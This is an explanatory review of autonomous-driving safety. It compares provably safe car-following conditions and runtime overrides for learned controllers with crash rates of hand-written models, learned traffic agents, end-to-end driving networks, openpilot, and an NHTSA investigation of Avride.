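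A few of the crashes were simulation artefacts. In 181 of the drives behind IDM leaders and 40 of those behind braking leaders, the follower crashed even when it braked from the start, which the theorem rules out. Prebet and colleagues traced these "Euler crashes" to the simulator's update method, the problem Jin warns about. With steps of a tenth of a second, a car braking from 20 m/s travels 1 m farther than it would in continuous motion, enough to hit a stationary leader if the margin is small. These crashes disappeared with finer steps, but the network's own driving still ended in a crash in almost all of the same cases.

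### Three uses of the proved condition

In the simplest use, a monitor applies the test to each action before the car takes it, and brakes instead if the action fails. The monitor needs no access to the network's internals.

A second kind of override keeps more of what the network has learned. It removes the actions that fail the test and carries out the highest-scoring action that remains. In the example with a spacing of 40 m, if the network scores accelerating highest, the fallback would brake, but the second method would hold the car's speed if the network scored that above braking.

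Prebet and colleagues applied both overrides to the unchanged first network and ran it 1,000 times in each kind of traffic. In the runs with a hard-braking leader, the follower again had minimum braking.

| Controller | Reward, IDM leader | Crashes, IDM leader | Reward, hard-braking leader | Crashes, hard-braking leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 17.63 | 0% | 5.44 | 99.6% |
| Fallback to braking | 16.72 | 0% | 16.47 | 0% |
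| Likeliest safe action | 17.63 | 0% | 16.47 | 0% |

This is one of the cleanest comparisons between driving with and without a safety rule, because the network is the same in every row. Adding the rule took the network from crashing almost every time to never crashing. In ordinary traffic, the fallback reduced the reward by 5%, while choosing the most likely safe action did not reduce it.

The difference probably comes from holding speed. The car did so in 6.3% of time steps with the second method and never with the fallback. Since the fallback lets safe actions through, the network never chose holding speed first when it was safe. It alternated between accelerating and braking, and holding speed was useful only as a second choice.

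A network that passes verification in advance needs no monitor while it drives. That would help where there is no obvious fallback, or where the controller chooses from a continuous range of accelerations. Verification in advance is also the only one of the three methods that shows where a network goes wrong before it drives. But it takes hours of computing, which limits the size of the network, and it may end without a safe network. Neither of the two highway networks passed. Teuber and colleagues did use the method to prove unlimited-time safety for a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions, though only in some scenarios. In others, they obtained a list of unsafe regions.

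### An override without a proof of motion

Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues built an override for the same case study from the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formula, described in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*. They used a model checker, a program that examines the possible states of a system, to verify that the override commands the car to slow down whenever the gap is too short. This proves that the software follows its rule, but not that following the rule prevents a collision, which the theorem of Prebet and colleagues proves.

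Bombarda and colleagues used the agents supplied with the case study, so their override's "slower" command presumably lowered a target speed and could have made the car accelerate.

The override still worked well in simulation. One of the supplied agents had been rewarded in training for causing collisions. On a single lane, at each of two response times, this agent crashed in all 50 runs without the override and in none of 50 with it. Each run lasted up to 100 seconds. The override changed about half of the agent's decisions. In its slowest configuration it took about 30 milliseconds per decision, well within the half-second between decisions.

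The tests also show that an overly cautious rule can keep a car from making progress. One version of the override always required the distance that would be safe at top speed behind a stationary car. With a one-second response time, the ordinary agent had no single-lane crashes on its own and covered 970 m in 100 seconds, but under this override it covered only 80 m. The override slowed the car until the leader was out of sight and then switched off, after which the agent slowed to a stop on its own. A version that based the required distance on the current speeds, and also made the car speed up when the gap was ample, covered 1,440 m without a crash.

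### What happens when an assumption fails

The guarantee depends on exact knowledge of positions and speeds. In the example, the 30 m spacing required to hold speed assumes that the leader needs 40 m to stop. If the sensors measure the leader's speed as 20 m/s but it is actually 18 m/s, the leader needs only 32.4 m. The required spacing is then 7.6 m longer than the monitor calculates, so the monitor may approve an action that ends in a crash.

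A car may also fail to see its leader at all. Bombarda and colleagues recorded one crash in 800 runs with the override, compared with 210 in 400 runs without it. The one crash with the override happened on a three-lane road. The simulator reported only the four nearest vehicles ahead, and the agent did not see the car in its own lane until it was overtaking another vehicle. With one decision a second, the override reacted too late. It had no such crash when they doubled the decision rate, including in 50 additional runs, but faster reactions make up for a late sighting only if there is still room to stop.

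Knowing the braking limits is just as important. If a heavy load reduces the follower's braking from 4 to 3 m/s², its stopping distance from 20 m/s grows from 50 to 67 m. The monitor would still let the follower hold its speed at a spacing just over 30 m, and if the leader then made an emergency stop, the follower would hit it at about 10 m/s.

The method that picks the safe action with the highest probability normally intervenes only while the surroundings behave as the model predicts. Prebet and colleagues found that the simulator departed from the model so often that this check would have switched the override off in most states. They instead checked only whether the current state satisfied the invariant, and then had to loosen its speed limits because the simulator occasionally produced speeds outside the permitted range.

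The proof treats numbers as exact, but computers round them. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) addresses how to guarantee safe control despite this rounding. Fewer studies test verified controllers on physical vehicles. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) drove a small racing car with a verified neural controller and found that verification correlated strongly with safe behavior where the surroundings resembled the model. They also documented faults in the car's LiDAR, the laser sensor that measured distances.

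The restriction to one lane excludes cut-ins, which are a common danger. If a car cuts in 8 m ahead at the same 20 m/s, the gap is shorter than the 10 m that even immediate braking requires. The invariant is then false and no action is guaranteed to be safe, although braking is probably still the best choice.

Even on one lane, the theorems cover only one other car at a time. Prebet and colleagues proved separate results for a car ahead, where the fallback is to brake, and a car behind, where the fallback is to accelerate. These fallbacks would conflict for a car caught between a braking leader and a fast-approaching truck.

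## Hand-written models that crash, and trained models that do better

Particular driving rules can be proven safe, but most hand-written car-following models have no such proof, and some of them crash. Some networks trained in rollouts have collided less often than the IDM. These findings suggest that a hand-written model is not necessarily safer than a learned one.

### Two formulas that hit the car ahead

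In *Evaluating Parametric Car-Following Models in Naturalistic Congestion*, the optimal velocity model and the full velocity difference model hit the leader in two of 60 congested sequences. The recordings cover about two hours of stop-and-go driving near Ann Arbor, Michigan. The IDM, the Gipps model, and an extension of the IDM for adaptive cruise control never collided.

The optimal velocity model gives each gap a target speed $V(s)$ and moves the car's speed towards it:

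$$a=\alpha\,[V(s)-v]$$

With the constants that best fitted the congested driving, $\alpha$ is 0.83 per second and the target speed in m/s is

$$V(s)=11.07\left[\tanh\!\left(\frac{s-2.83}{12.24}-0.39\right)+0.371\right]$$

Neither formula includes the leader's speed. Suppose the follower is travelling at 10 m/s, 20 m behind a stationary car. The target speed for a 20 m gap is 12.6 m/s, so the follower accelerates at 2.2 m/s². It starts braking only when the gap has shrunk to about 15 m, never brakes harder than 4.8 m/s², and hits the stationary car after about 2.5 seconds at roughly 3 m/s. Steady braking at just over 2.5 m/s² from the start would have avoided the crash.

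The researchers suspect that the cause is the lack of a hard minimum distance. An earlier version of the target-speed function had caused frequent collisions, so they shifted it to make the target speed zero at a gap of 2.83 m. But the shift only lowers the target speed, and the car still takes time to reach it. A car travelling at 5 m/s with a target of zero covers about 6 m (5 ÷ 0.83) before it stops.

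Treiber and colleagues had already blamed the crashes on the model's missing response to relative speed. They wrote that the optimal velocity model avoids crashes only if $1/\alpha$, the time a car takes to adjust its speed, is below 0.9 s when the other constants have typical values. The fitted value here is 1.2 s. *Traffic and Related Self-Driven Many-Particle Systems*, a review of traffic physics, also reports that the model produces accidents when fast cars approach standing ones.

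The full velocity difference model is supposed to fix this by adding a term $\lambda r$. With a published value of $\lambda$ = 0.2, closing at 10 m/s adds 2 m/s² of braking. In the Ann Arbor study, the fitting procedure reduced $\lambda$ to 0.001, the lowest value it allowed, so closing at the same speed adds only 0.01 m/s². Relative speeds vary little in congestion, so the term hardly affects the fit. Fitting the model to ordinary driving therefore nearly removed the term that mattered most in an emergency. Similarly, tuning a physics-informed network for accuracy tends to remove the hand-written model from its training.

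Both formulas also satisfy the three rational driving constraints. The optimal velocity model doesn't respond to relative speed, but the constraints allow that.

Two collisions in 60 sequences are too few to estimate a collision rate, and the other three models, which had no collisions, could still have a true rate of up to about 5%.

### Braking that no car can deliver

The IDM's freedom from collisions depends on braking that can exceed what a car is able to do. Take again the follower at 30 m/s, 80 m behind a stationary car, this time with these constants: maximum acceleration 1 m/s², comfortable braking 1.5 m/s², time gap 1.5 s, standstill gap 2 m and desired speed 33 m/s. The desired spacing is

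$$s^*=2+30\times1.5+\frac{30\times30}{2\sqrt{1\times1.5}}=2+45+367=414\ \text{m}$$

and the acceleration is

$$a=1-\left(\frac{30}{33}\right)^4-\left(\frac{414}{80}\right)^2=1-0.7-26.8\approx-26.5\ \text{m/s}^2$$

This is almost three times the deceleration of about 9 m/s² that real brakes can deliver in an emergency, and almost five times the steady 5.6 m/s² that would be enough. The excess is deliberate, and *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2025) lists it among the model's design principles.

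Limiting the braking to 9 m/s² does not cause a crash in this example, because the car then needs only 50 m to stop. If the gap were 45 m, the formula would give a braking rate of about 85 m/s², and a car limited to 9 m/s² would hit the stationary car at 9.5 m/s.

*Limitations and Improvements of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM)* (Albeaik, Bayen and colleagues, 2021) proves that an IDM follower always keeps some positive gap, as long as nothing limits its braking and the equations still have a solution. The guaranteed gap can be tiny because the proof ignores most of the formula's braking. In the 80 m example it is about 8 mm, although the car would normally stop about 2 m away. The guarantee no longer holds when braking is limited, and the paper constructs a case in which the follower drives through its leader.

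The condition that a solution exists also matters. If a follower stands 1 m behind its leader and its standstill gap is 2 m, the formula gives 1 − (2/1)² = −3 m/s², so the car starts to reverse. From some starting states, the speed falls to minus infinity within a finite time. Albeaik and colleagues note that such states may arise often in simulations with lane changes and ramps. Popular traffic simulators, including SUMO and Aimsun, clip impossible values, so the model they run may lack the properties of the one in the proof. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025), which simulated braking after a remotely driven car loses its connection, also used a modified IDM to prevent unlimited braking and reversing.

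In steady following, a real car's brakes are usually strong enough to prevent a crash. With the constants above, the IDM settles 83 m behind a leader at 30 m/s. If the leader then brakes at 9 m/s² to a standstill, the follower has 133 m to stop in and needs to brake at an average of 3.4 m/s². The braking limit matters mainly when a car cuts in, when the sensors detect a stopped vehicle late, or when the IDM has been fitted to drivers who follow closely. A benchmark should give all models the same braking limit. Otherwise, the IDM may avoid a crash by braking harder than any real car could, while a learned model is limited to 3 m/s².

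### A safety rule with a part missing

Even a rule written to prevent collisions can fail if it leaves out a case. Lin and Li (2023), in *An Efficient Safety-oriented Car-following Model for Connected Automated Vehicles Considering Discrete Signals*, designed a controller for vehicles that exchange data by radio ten times a second. At each decision, the follower takes the highest acceleration that would still be safe if the leader braked as hard as it could. The rule checks the gap when the braking starts, when the two vehicles' speeds are equal, and when both have stopped. Lin and Li removed each check in turn and each time found a situation in which the follower crashed.

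Without the start check, a small car began 1 m behind a midsize vehicle as both pulled away from rest. Its speed zigzagged around the leader's but was above it more often than below, so the gap slowly closed until the two collided. This happened because the follower could change its acceleration only every tenth of a second. Lin and Li point out that a continuous controller would not have crashed.

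Without the end check, a large vehicle followed a midsize one too closely. In the study, the large vehicle can brake at no more than 0.6 m/s² and the midsize one at no more than 0.9 m/s². From 8 m/s, the large vehicle needs 53 m to stop and the midsize one needs 36 m, so the follower needs about 18 m of extra room, plus an allowance for delays. With the full rule, the large vehicle kept a gap about 20 m longer than without the check.

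The midway check is the easiest to overlook. It matters when the follower has better brakes than the leader. Suppose a small car that can brake at 1.5 m/s² is travelling at 16.7 m/s, 5 m behind a truck that is travelling at 12.5 m/s and can brake at 0.6 m/s². If both brake fully at once, the car needs 93 m to stop and the truck needs 130 m. The end check therefore finds plenty of room. But the car is faster than the truck for the first 4.6 seconds, and in that time it gains

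$$\frac{(16.7-12.5)^2}{2\,(1.5-0.6)}\approx9.6\ \text{m}$$

on a truck that was only 5 m ahead. In Lin and Li's own simulation of this kind of case, the final gap was exactly the planned 1 m, but the vehicles had already collided on the way.

According to Lin and Li, the Gipps model and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety check for a collision only at the end of braking. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety avoids collisions midway through braking by assuming that the follower never brakes harder than the leader, which makes a car with good brakes keep a longer gap than it needs.

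Lin and Li designed the three situations to trigger the crashes, so the results don't show how often an incomplete rule would fail on the road. The braking limits are also far gentler than real emergency braking, which lengthens the distances but doesn't change the logic.

### Which standard models can be proved safe

Jin asked which well-known formulas satisfy a fuller list of requirements. The car must keep a minimum gap, never reverse, stay within limits on acceleration and braking, and be able to stop within a distance a human driver would find normal. In the main test, the car drove at about 30 m/s toward a stationary car.

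| Model | Result of the approach | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Newell's model, no limit on braking | Stops safely | Brakes at up to 18.75 m/s² |
| Newell's model, braking limited to 1.67 m/s² | Crashes | Starts braking about 50 m away but needs 269 m |
| IDM | Stops without a collision | Starts braking more than 1,000 m away and rolls backwards at the end |
| Simplified Gipps model | Stops safely with comfortable braking | May give no valid speed at very short gaps |

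Newell's model sets the speed so that the car keeps a fixed time gap. Adding a braking limit to this otherwise collision-free formula caused crashes, the same effect Albeaik and colleagues found for the IDM. The calculation of when to start braking has to include the limit. (Jin's text gives the braking limit in the second row as 2 m/s², but the printed distances match 1.67 m/s².)

Jin therefore proposed a replacement in a companion paper. Far from its leader, the car follows the limited version of Newell's model. Once it needs to prepare to stop, it brakes at

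$$\frac{v^2}{2D},\qquad D=s-\tfrac12v\tau'+\frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2\beta_{\text{lead}}}$$

where $s$ is the gap less a small safety cushion, $\tau'$ is the reaction time and $\beta_{\text{lead}}$ is the leader's assumed braking rate. $D$ is the distance available for stopping if the leader brakes too, so the formula gives the constant braking that would just use it up. Approaching a stationary car at 30 m/s, the follower starts braking about 300 m away, at 1.6 m/s².

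Jin proves that this model never collides, reverses or exceeds its braking limit, provided it starts in a state where comfortable braking is enough to avoid a collision. At 30 m/s and 80 m from a stationary car, comfortable braking is not enough, and the model does not define an acceleration. Jin leaves such emergencies to later work. The deceleration also jumps when braking begins, because the model does not limit jerk, and Jin has not yet tested the model on recorded driving.

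Another problem is that Jin assumes the follower brakes at least as hard as the leader, but one step of the proof requires that it brake *no harder* than the leader. The stated assumption allows the midway collision. In the example with the small car 5 m behind the truck, the state counts as normal driving under Jin's conditions. The model applies its full 1.5 m/s², and the car still hits the truck. If both vehicles have the same braking limit, both versions of the assumption hold and this gap in the proof closes.

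### Networks trained in rollouts against the IDM

The best evidence that training can replace rules comes from a comparison at Bosch. *Analyzing Closed-loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models* (Bitzer, Cimurs and colleagues, 2024) used exiD, which contains drone recordings of traffic at German motorway entries and exits. The researchers cut the recordings into 5,750 ten-second pieces and kept 552 for testing. In the tests, each model controlled about 26 vehicles at once and made two decisions a second.

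Bitzer and colleagues gave all the learned models essentially the same network but trained them differently. Some versions learned to predict one step at a time from recorded states. Others trained in full ten-second rollouts. Every step of the simulation was differentiable, so the program could calculate how an early action contributed to a position error many steps later and correct the network. Some versions also trained against a discriminator, as in generative adversarial imitation learning, or with a penalty for collisions. The IDM had an added rule for changing lanes.

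| Model | Vehicles that collided | Time off the road | Position error over 5 s (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM with lane-changing rule | 0.80% | 0% | 5.31 |
| One-step training, three versions | 2.67–3.10% | 4.4–7.1% | 2.22–4.15 |
| Rollouts | 0.51% | 0.7% | 1.25 |
| Rollouts and collision penalty | 0.39% | 2.5% | 3.57 |
| Rollouts and discriminator | 0.35–0.39% | 0.4–0.6% | 0.93–1.00 |
| Rollouts, discriminator and collision penalty | 0.17% | 1.5–2.3% | 1.47–1.48 |

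The results for the learned models are averages over five training runs. In the closest comparison, switching from one-step training to rollouts reduced the collision rate from 3.10% to 0.51%, though neither version had any rule about collisions. The rollout version had more training in total because it started from the one-step version's weights, but the extra training probably doesn't explain all of the sixfold reduction. This suggests that much of the danger in one-step networks comes from the training method.

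In Bitzer and colleagues' tables, six of the nine models trained while controlling all the vehicles collided less than the IDM, as did five of the nine trained while controlling one vehicle in replayed traffic. These results are less favourable than the paper's statement that the rollout-trained models "almost always" collided less than the IDM. All four models that combined a discriminator with one-step imitation did worse than the IDM, with collision rates between 1.70% and 2.87%.

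The comparison is also weak evidence about car-following on its own. The vehicles were merging and changing lanes, and the collision rate counts any overlap between two vehicles, so it does not separate rear-end crashes from sideswipes. The networks received information about the surrounding vehicles and the lanes, while the IDM responds only to the vehicle ahead. Earlier tests had shown that an IDM car can collide with vehicles joining from another lane. An IDM with a rule for merging traffic would have been a harder baseline to beat.

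The collision penalty resembles a rule. It roughly halved the collision rate of the networks trained with a discriminator, but it also made them leave the road about four times as often. The IDM cars never left the road. A developer who compared only collision rates would choose the models with the 0.17% rate, even though the penalty increased their time off the road.

*Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, a later paper, supports the finding about training but does not repeat the comparison with the IDM. In its intersection tests, training a network on its own mistakes lowered the collision rate from 2.07% to 1.31% when the network replanned every three seconds. The reduction was larger when it replanned every 1.5 seconds, from 5.88% to 1.51%.

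Networks trained on the consequences of their own actions can still crash, however, as the collisions in *FollowNet* showed. So can models that score highly for realism. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) examined SMART, a learned traffic model with the highest realism score in a Waymo competition for simulated road users. At one large junction with traffic lights, SMART's left-turning cars failed to give way to oncoming traffic, and several vehicles collided within two seconds. This is only one example, but giving way on a left turn is a basic rule that programmers can write directly into a hand-written simulator.

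## Complete driving systems in crash tests and on public roads

A car-following model receives its speed, spacing and relative speed as inputs. A complete driving system must estimate them from camera images or other sensors, and it also steers, changes lanes and turns. When such a system hits a stopped car, the fault may be in perception, the part that detects other road users, or in planning, the part that decides how to respond to them. Some simulated tests separate the two. In the clearest test, learned systems detected a stopped car and drove into it anyway, and a short hand-written rule prevented most of those crashes.

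### Two figures for the same crash test

UniAD and VAD are neural networks from 2023 that turn camera images into a planned path for the next three seconds. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that UniAD collided in 89% of runs in a simulated crash test and VAD in 93%. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) reports a collision rate of 66.7% for UniAD in the same test. Each figure is an average over three kinds of crash, only one of which involves a stopped vehicle.

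*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test, which is modelled on the collision-avoidance tests of Euro NCAP, the European program that rates new cars. The software reconstructs a recorded drive so that it can render camera images from positions near the original path. It then adds a vehicle that is stopped in the lane, approaching in the wrong lane or crossing from the side. In each rollout, the network plans from these images instead of from numbers, a simulated car follows the plan, and the software renders new images from the car's new position.

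If the car keeps its speed and steering, it crashes after about four seconds. A car travelling at 10 m/s starts 40 m from a stopped vehicle, so steady braking at 1.25 m/s² would be enough to avoid a collision. The table gives the percentage of runs with a collision.

| System | Stopped vehicle | Oncoming vehicle | Crossing vehicle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, network's plan alone | 87.8 | 98.4 | 79.6 | 88.6 |
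| UniAD with trajectory correction | 34.8 | 92.4 | 78.8 | 68.7 |
| UniAD as tested by Theocharous and colleagues | 33.1 | 90.2 | 76.8 | 66.7 |
| VAD, network's plan alone | 96.2 | 99.6 | 81.6 | 92.5 |
| VAD with trajectory correction | 28.7 | 73.6 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| Braking rule using UniAD's detections | 9.6 | 100 | 100 | 69.9 |
| Braking rule using VAD's detections | 6.0 | 100 | 100 | 68.7 |

A trajectory-correction step explains the gap between 89% and 66.7%. UniAD's developers added a hand-written optimiser that moves the planned points away from places where the network predicts other vehicles will be. Ljungbergh and colleagues ran UniAD with and without this step, and built a similar one for VAD. The rates for stopped vehicles show that Theocharous and colleagues used UniAD with the correction, since their 33.1% is close to the 34.8% with it and far from the 87.8% without it. The 89%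 therefore describes UniAD with the correction switched off, while the 93% describes VAD as its developers released it.

### The networks saw the stopped car

The hand-written correction cut collisions with stopped vehicles by more than half for UniAD and by more than two thirds for VAD. Each system used the same network with and without the correction, so the correction accounts for the difference.

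An even simpler rule did better, hitting the stopped vehicle in fewer than one run in ten. It brakes if the network detects an object in a corridor 4 m wide and as long as the distance the car covers in two seconds, and otherwise holds the car's speed. At 10 m/s, the corridor is 20 m long, and stopping within it requires a deceleration of 2.5 m/s².

The rule used the networks' own detections, so poor perception cannot explain most of the crashes. Ljungbergh and colleagues also checked the detections directly and found that, with the stopped vehicle 5 to 25 m away, UniAD located it at least 97% of the time.

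The scores show how little the car slowed down. A run without a collision scores 5 points, and a run with one scores

$$4\,\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{v_{\text{impact}}}{v_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

where $v_{\text{ref}}$ is the impact speed if the car does nothing. UniAD's uncorrected plans averaged 0.84 points with a stopped vehicle. The 12.2% of runs without a crash contribute 0.61 of this. The remaining 0.23 points, spread over the crashes, correspond to an impact speed only about 7% below $v_{\text{ref}}$.

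To prevent such crashes, VAD's developers trained it with penalties for plans that conflict with its own detections and predictions. Its uncorrected plans still hit the stopped vehicle more often than UniAD's did. Ljungbergh and colleagues conclude that the penalties' effect does not carry over to these dangerous scenes. RACER's penalty could fail in the same way in states not covered in training.

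The correction takes too little account of the car's size, so some adjusted paths still clip the obstacle. It also moves each planned point separately. If one point lies in front of the obstacle and the next behind it, the optimiser can push them in opposite directions, and in some runs the car sped up just before the impact.

The braking rule cannot replace a complete planner either. A car using it hit every oncoming and crossing vehicle, whereas VAD with the correction avoided about half of the crossing ones. Braking alone cannot prevent a head-on crash, though it did reduce the impact speed.

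These percentages are less precise than they would be if the runs were independent. The 2,000 runs in the full test repeat 20 scenarios 100 times each, with small random changes, and all the scenarios come from 14 recorded drives.

### Hand-written planners using a learned system's eyes

A two-second braking rule can only slow the car. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) tested whether full hand-written planners would also outperform UniAD's learned planner. Look kept UniAD's perception and replaced only the planner, trying 16 combinations of textbook methods for finding a path and choosing a speed. All of them ran in HUGSIM, a simulator that also renders camera images from real drives and inserts other cars.

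UniAD's own planner, with its correction step on, hit a standing car in 31 of 80 scenarios, while the best hand-written planner did so in 13. In one scenario, UniAD's planner ran into the back of a car travelling at 2 m/s, while the hand-written planner slowed down and followed it.

Over all 436 scenarios, the best hand-written planner raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. It searches for a path that the car can physically drive, then optimises the motion along it and checks each moment against the predicted positions of other cars. Its score is probably slightly too high, because Look picked the best of 16 combinations using the test scores. But the runner-up scored 41.0, so the gain does not depend on a single combination.

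Seven of the 16 hand-written planners scored below UniAD's planner. All 16 collided less often per step than UniAD's, so the seven scored lower mostly because they drove slowly. The weakest group barely accelerated from the starting speed and completed little of the route. An overly cautious rule had the same effect in the highway tests of Bombarda and colleagues.

Look also gives some evidence of whether detection or planning caused each crash. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best hand-written planner completed the route using the same detections, so a better plan was possible. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the fault could lie in either detection or planning.

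The hand-written planner brought no improvement when other cars deliberately steered at it. UniAD did not predict these turns, and a planner that checks its path against wrong predictions will approve a path that leads to a crash. HUGSIM also favours planners that swerve around stationary cars, because it does not penalise driving in the oncoming lane.

### Twenty-eight kinds of event

Bao and colleagues' NavSafe-∞, a 2026 benchmark, covers a much wider range of dangers. Gao and colleagues report that across the benchmark's 28 kinds of event, the best of 20 learned systems succeeded in 62% of cases, compared with 81% for a rule-based planner. Systems that scored better in tests without a rollout did not reliably succeed more often.

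*Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) reports that a learned system called ReCogDrive succeeded 29.4% of the time on a benchmark of 280 scenarios based on real driving logs. Each run begins with two seconds of the recorded drive, according to *AutoAgent0* (2026). The system then takes over until it succeeds, fails or runs out of time. The final score gives every scenario equal weight, however many valid runs it has.

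The difference of 19 percentage points is hard to attribute to rules alone. Look points out that the rule-based planners that beat learned ones on an earlier benchmark were given the exact positions of other road users and a detailed map. If the rule-based planner in NavSafe-∞ had the same help, part of its lead came from that information. Many of the events also have little to do with following the vehicle ahead. Even so, the rule-based planner failed in almost one case in five.

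Car-following errors account for only a small share of the failures in some other tests. Gao and colleagues had six learned systems drive 269 turns in three simulators. The systems failed most of them, usually by leaving the road or missing the turn. Only about a tenth of the failed turns ended in an at-fault collision with another vehicle.

### Newer models and a car in their path

Many systems newer than UniAD and VAD start from a large model already trained on images and text, or on video, in the hope that its general knowledge will help in rare situations. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested six of these systems by editing a stationary car or a pedestrian into real camera images, directly in the path the camera car had driven. They compared each system's plan for the edited scene with its plan for the original. The two scenes are otherwise identical,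 so any difference between the plans is a reaction to the inserted object.

The cars in these scenes travelled at 5 to 40 km/h. At 40 km/h, a driver two seconds from a stationary car can stop by braking at roughly 3 m/s². The table shows how much the inserted car raised the share of safe plans at this distance.

| Model | Increase in safe plans (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 28.8 |
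| Alpamayo 2 | 22.4 |
| DriveWAM | 5.6 |
| AutoVLA | 3.3 |
| SimWAM | 2.3 |
| ReCogDrive | 1.9 |

A model that did not respond to the car at all would score zero, and four of the six models scored close to zero. When these four hit an inserted object, their average impact speed was less than 2 km/h lower than if they had not responded to it. Excluding scenes where even braking at 8 m/s² could not have prevented a crash made little difference.

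The two Alpamayo models write out their reasoning before they plan, which gives some insight into the cause. On scenes from the same kind of data they were trained on, Alpamayo 1.5 described the inserted car as stationary in only 33% of cases and Alpamayo 2 in 24%. Theodoridis and colleagues suspect that the training data biased the models towards treating a car ahead as moving. With pedestrians, the written reasoning usually identified the danger, but the models did not brake enough. A single rule might not fix both problems, because the first is in how the models interpret the scene and the second is in how they act. A braking rule that relied on the model's incorrect description of the car ahead as moving would also brake too late.

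This test evaluates one plan at a time. A model that replans several times a second might react in a later plan, but little time remains two seconds before impact.

Theodoridis and colleagues gave the part of ReCogDrive that produces its actions brief further training on edited scenes, and the model learned to brake hard. It also braked in real, unedited scenes and for kinds of objects that were not in this training, while its ordinary driving hardly changed. This supports the view that the original training data contained too few emergencies.

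### Fewer collisions with a larger trajectory error

Theocharous and colleagues tested the effect of such training in rollouts. They created 100 dangerous scenes from ordinary recordings by moving a vehicle onto a collision course, and paired each scene with a path that avoids the crash. They trained UniAD and another network, SparseDrive, on these scenes and 100 ordinary ones. SparseDrive bases its plans on a fixed list of 18 typical paths, so they also added nine evasive paths to the list.

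The table shows trajectory error and collision rates for each network. Trajectory error is the distance between the planned position and a reference position three seconds ahead, measured in a test without a rollout. The collision rates come from the NeuroNCAP rollouts.

| Network | Trajectory error, dangerous scenes (m) | Trajectory error, ordinary driving (m) | Collisions, all types | Collisions, stopped vehicle |
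|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD before training | 16.77 | 1.77 | 66.7% | 33.1% |
| UniAD after training | 1.99 | 1.73 | 65.2% | 23.1% |
| SparseDrive before training | 1.97 | 0.95 | 52.7% | 56.3% |
| SparseDrive after training | 2.39 | 1.62 | 28.2% | 19.7% |

SparseDrive's collision rate fell by almost half, although its trajectory error rose in both kinds of scene. UniAD's trajectory error in dangerous scenes fell by 88%, but its overall collision rate barely changed. Choosing between the two trained networks by their error in dangerous scenes would favor UniAD, which crashed more than twice as often as SparseDrive.

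One reason is that the error measures the distance from a single reference path. If the reference swerves left around an obstacle, a plan that brakes safely in the lane has a large error. A plan that follows the reference closely but turns half a metre too little may have a small error and still hit the obstacle.

When Theocharous and colleagues added the extra paths without further training, SparseDrive's collision rate rose to 57.0%. The improvement came from the training, which barely changed SparseDrive's ability to detect the other vehicle (96.7% compared with 93.5%).

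The 28.2% may be slightly optimistic, because Theocharous and colleagues report the result from the second of five rounds of training, when SparseDrive did best in rollouts. The training also relied on hand-written methods, since the network learned to copy safe paths produced by a textbook path-search algorithm or a simple braking procedure. It needed neither while driving, but it still hit the stopped vehicle in about one run in five.

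### openpilot's learned estimate and speed rule

openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from the company comma.ai, combines learning with a rule. A neural network plans a path and also estimates the state of the vehicle ahead. A hand-written controller uses that estimate to limit the car's speed. In Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, the target speed is

$$v^*=\min(v_{\text{set}},\;v_{\text{curve}},\;v_{\text{lead}})$$

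Here $v_{\text{set}}$ comes from the current speed and the network's plan, $v_{\text{curve}}$ is the highest comfortable speed for the bend ahead, and $v_{\text{lead}}$ is the limit that openpilot's controller sets for following the leader. If the three values are 25, 18 and 12 m/s, the car slows towards 12 m/s. The network's plan determines where the car goes but cannot override the limit for the leader.

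Gao and colleagues adapted openpilot's network to follow a route and make turns, then tested it in 433 simulated scenes. The car caused a frontal collision in 15 scenes with all three limits in place and in 76 without the leader limit. The version without the leader limit also lacked two special rules for the competition the team had entered, but removing those two rules alone hardly changed the score.

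There were between 12 and 18 frontal collisions with every training variant the study compared. The study concludes that safe braking depends on both the learned estimate of the lead vehicle and the rule that uses it. This conclusion follows partly from how the network was trained, because none of its training targets for the simulated drives included slowing down. The study did not test whether the network could learn to brake.

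The collision figures suggest that training can have some effect. With the same speed rules, openpilot's original network caused 38 frontal collisions, and training on recordings of human drivers reduced this to 15. The original network could not follow a route and often left the road or stalled, so the two networks drove under different circumstances. Still, the speed rules alone did not keep the number of collisions low.

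The rule also depends on the network, because the controller cannot brake for a stopped car that the network fails to detect. A competing system in the same test produced no estimate of the leader, so Gao and colleagues could not apply the leader limit to it.

A car-following rule would not cover many of the remaining crashes. The adapted network caused 44 frontal collisions over three training runs. Of the 10 in left turns, 9 involved crossing or oncoming vehicles, which are not leaders in the usual sense. Of the 12 in right turns, however, 7 were with stationary vehicles.

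### The Avride investigation and recall

In simulation, researchers can switch a rule off and run the same scene again. They can rarely make such a comparison for road incidents, and public records often describe what a car did but not which part of the software was responsible.

On May 6, 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Avride, a start-up that runs some of its automated cars on Uber's platform. NHTSA's opening file lists 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which caused an injury. The agency questioned how competently the cars changed lanes and responded to other vehicles. According to Reuters' *US Opens Probe Into Start-Up Avride Self-Driving Crashes in Texas* (2026), it also thought the cars might be inappropriately assertive.

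According to the Machine Record, a register of AI incidents, some of the cars that crashed had failed to slow or stop for slow or stationary vehicles. Others changed lanes into another vehicle's path or hit objects that partly blocked the lane. Every car had a safety monitor in the driver's seat.

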